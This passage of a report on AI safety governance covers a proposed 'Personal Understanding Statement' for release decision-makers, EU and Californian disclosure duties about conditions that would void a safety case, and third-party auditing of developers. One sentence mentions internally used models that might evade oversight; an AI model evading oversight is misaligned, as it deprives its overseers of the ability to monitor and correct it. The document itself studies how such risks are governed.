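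Barrett and colleagues warn that speed also leaves managers less time to examine each case, and that software can now generate safety documents that look coherent even if nobody understands them. They propose that the decision-maker should write a short "Personal Understanding Statement", whose top claim is that they understand enough to decide. To support this claim, the decision-maker has to show that they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise the case. They also have to keep a register of what they don't understand and whether it matters.

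They also suggest treating unease as a prompt to look for a defeater. This would give a manager a respectable way to record a worry that isn't yet precise enough to defend in a meeting. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of understanding for their example but didn't try them on anyone, so it is unclear how well a busy executive would do, or whether a poor result would delay a release.

### Legal duties to disclose what would void the case

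European rules come closest to requiring developers to record defeaters. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter requires developers that sign to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The report must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Developers must update the report if they later have good reason to think that something has seriously undermined the justification.

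A condition of this kind is a defeater that isn't true yet, such as "a new tool makes the model much better at cyberattacks". Stating it in advance lets the developer monitor for it and makes it harder for the developer to claim later that the change didn't matter. But the duty is narrower than Assurance 2.0's rules because it concerns what might change in future. A developer could meet it without listing the doubts it considered and dismissed before release.

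California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The Act does not require them to state what would invalidate their justification. OpenAI (2026) responded to the Californian and European rules with a single document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models it has released and, in some cases, models in internal use that might evade oversight.

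Other measures concern who checks the developer's claims. OpenAI has backed two Californian bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company also agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An auditor can do more with a written list of conditions and doubts than with a general assurance that the risks are acceptable, so the two kinds of duty would work better together.
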